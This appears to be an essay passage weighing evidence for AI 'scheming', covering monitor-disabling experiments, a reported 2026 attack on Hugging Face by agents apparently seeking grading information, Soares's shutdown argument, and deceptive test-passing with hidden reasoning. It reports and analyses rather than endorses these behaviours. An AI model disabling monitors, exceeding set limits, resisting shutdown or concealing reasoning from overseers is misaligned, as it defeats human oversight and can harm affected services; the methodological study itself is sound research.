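Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticised research on whether AI systems "scheme", which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. They compared it to 1970s research on whether apes could learn human language. They argued that the ape research attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes, and lacked a strong theoretical framework, and that research on scheming risks repeating these mistakes.

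One definition requires a system to have a goal, hide it, and act strategically. A model that switches off a monitoring program in a test does not necessarily meet any of these conditions. Its instructions may have led it to do so, or it may have imitated a story about a rogue AI.

Both sides' claims can be stated without the words "scheme" or "goal". The critics say these tests do not establish that a model was working towards a hidden outcome of its own. The experimenters' more modest claim is that, under some conditions, models take steps that would defeat human oversight. Both claims can be true of the same test, so part of the dispute disappears if researchers report what the model did and make no claim about why.

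The more modest claim that a model has a stable tendency still needs controls, as much as a claim about a hidden goal does. Suppose a model switches off the monitor in 12 runs out of 100 when the monitor would interrupt its task. If it also does so in 11 runs out of 100 when the monitor doesn't affect the task, the task explains very little. If it never does so in that control condition, the task probably matters, but the experimenters would still have to vary the wording and the setting to find out whether the model keeps overcoming this kind of obstacle.

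*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* raises the opposite problem for behavioural tests. A system with misaligned internal goals could behave well, or deliberately fail a test, if that served its goals. Researchers who worry about scheming can therefore reply that a lack of suspicious behaviour doesn't show a model is safe. This is a good reason to look inside models, but it isn't evidence that any particular model has a hidden goal. If someone treats bad behaviour as evidence of scheming and good behaviour as concealment, no behavioural result could count against their claim.

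### What motivated the Hugging Face attack?

The same problem arises outside controlled experiments. The former Anthropic researcher mentioned earlier described the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as part of a "general strategy" to understand how the agents would be graded.

That description could mean at least three things:

- In their written reasoning, the agents discussed how they would be graded.
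- If the agents had already known how they would be graded, they would have been less likely to attack.
- The agents had internal states that represented learning about the grading as an outcome, and these states guided their actions.

The agents' written reasoning would be direct evidence of what they discussed, but weaker evidence of what they would have done if they had known more, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always determine its actions. Researchers could test what better-informed agents would do by rerunning the situation in a sealed simulation, explaining the grading to some groups of agents, and seeing whether those groups attacked less often. Only evidence from the agents' activations could show much about their internal states.

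Salvaggio, who objects to the industry's habit of reading intentions into what models do, could reject the claim about internal states but accept the one about what the agents would have done. The second claim is useful without any theory of the agents' minds. If it is true, developers might prevent some attacks by changing what agents know about scoring; otherwise they will need a different remedy.

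Even if explaining the grading did prevent such attacks, the agents might not have had a lasting goal of finding out how people grade them. They might only have been trying to do well on their current task, or reinforcement learning might have given them a more general tendency to investigate whatever determines their score. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving the agents similar work with no score, or instructions that make the score irrelevant. If the agents still tried to find out how they would be graded, the tendency would seem to come from training.

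### Which sense do arguments about AI risk need?

Arguments for AI risk differ in what they require of a system. An objection can therefore defeat one argument and leave another untouched.

| Argument | What the AI system must do | Does it need an internal goal? |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause harm | Carry out harmful instructions well | No |
| AI gets round its operators as it gets round other obstacles | Pursue an outcome even when people try to stop it | No |
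| Training produces AI that pursues something nobody intended | Bring about the wrong outcome in new circumstances | No, but finding one could help predict the behaviour |
| AI behaves well in tests in order to do something else later | Connect its behaviour now with an outcome it will pursue later | Yes |

The argument about harmful use doesn't depend on the AI having goals. Computational Complexity takes this argument most seriously, along with misplaced trust in AI. Someone can therefore hold that computers never want anything and still think that AI is dangerous.

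The argument that an AI system would get round its operators depends on the system robustly pursuing outcomes. Soares makes this argument at the end of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, where he says that a system built to overcome obstacles would treat people who try to shut it down as one more obstacle. Critics who reply that AI isn't alive, has no feelings or has no right to decide are answering a claim he didn't make.

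Soares's conclusion goes beyond his evidence about long tasks. A commenter on his post calls the inference a "sleight of hand". If an AI wants X only in the sense that it finds good ways to get X when asked, people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. The commenter says arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what the AI wants.

Without "want", the argument has two steps:

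1. An agent that completes long tasks must keep returning to an outcome after setbacks.
2. An agent that keeps returning to an outcome will try to get round people who want to stop it.

Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1. The repair agent described earlier might try five ways of fixing a program and still stop as soon as the user tells it to. Soares also needs the premise that agents treat their operators' instructions to stop as they treat other setbacks. A defender can reply that his title claims only that ability goes with wanting, and that whether people can control the wants is a separate question. That is a fair reading of the title, but the remark about shutdown depends on whether people can control the wants.

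The Hugging Face incident is some evidence for the missing premise, because the agents went past limits people had set. It is weaker evidence about shutdown, since an agent that breaks out of its permitted area might still obey a direct order to stop.

A review comment on Soares's post lists ways a system could pursue long-term outcomes without turning on its operators. The system might also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to do so even when that conflicts with the outcome. It might not pursue the outcome in unfamiliar situations where betraying people would help. Developers might also keep people involved and avoid building systems that complete long tasks on their own.

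Another commenter doubts that goals always protect themselves. In a healthy economy, somebody may start an apple pie business when it is profitable and close it when it isn't, without the business fighting to survive. The commenter thinks many human desires come and go in the same way. Someone replies on the same page that the owner probably wants money, status or a living for their family, and that these aims are more persistent. This disagreement is substantive, because it concerns whether an AI's aims would be more like the pie business or the owner's reasons for running it.

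The behavioural sense can also miss a danger. One commenter imagines an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, which could design a fusion power plant and plan its construction without acting on the world. Another replies that the oracle would have to anticipate obstacles much as an agent does. On a behavioural definition, the oracle would want nothing until somebody connected it to tools, and might then want many things, even though the network hadn't changed. So anyone assessing the risk from a system also has to consider what people could build with it.

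Some warnings claim more than the behaviour shows. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who told an audience at Davos that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive". If an agent avoids being switched off during a test because it hasn't finished its task, this shows that it will sometimes keep itself running to finish, but not that it tends to keep itself running for its own sake. Researchers could check by giving the same agent a task that it can complete only by switching itself off. An agent that aimed only to complete the task would switch itself off, while one with a will to survive might delay or give reasons not to.

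The argument about unintended outcomes depends on what systems do when circumstances change. The ambulance that learned to head for the north-east corner would go to the wrong place whether or not anything inside it represented that corner, so showing that it has no such representation does not show that the hospital's patients are safe. A researcher who finds a representation of the corner still has to show that it affects where the ambulance goes.

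The argument about deception needs a stronger sense of "goal". To behave well in tests for the sake of a later outcome, a system must represent that outcome, or be able to represent it again when needed, and work out that behaving well now will help bring it about. People may notice this reasoning if the system writes it where they can read it, so the most worrying version also requires the reasoning to stay in the activations or be disguised in the text. A simpler system might behave well in tests and badly elsewhere because training gave it two sets of habits. It could do as much harm, but it would not be deceiving anyone in pursuit of a goal, and it would have no reason to adapt when the tests changed.

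Summerfield and colleagues' demand for better evidence is most relevant to this argument, which does depend on covert pursuit of a goal. Completing long tasks, preparing a rhyme or fitting a rule to a sequence doesn't show that a system is covertly pursuing one. Good behaviour in ordinary tests doesn't show that a system isn't deceptive either, since a deceptive system would also pass. More informative experiments would vary whether the system has reason to think it is being watched, and look for an internal state that explains any difference in its behaviour.
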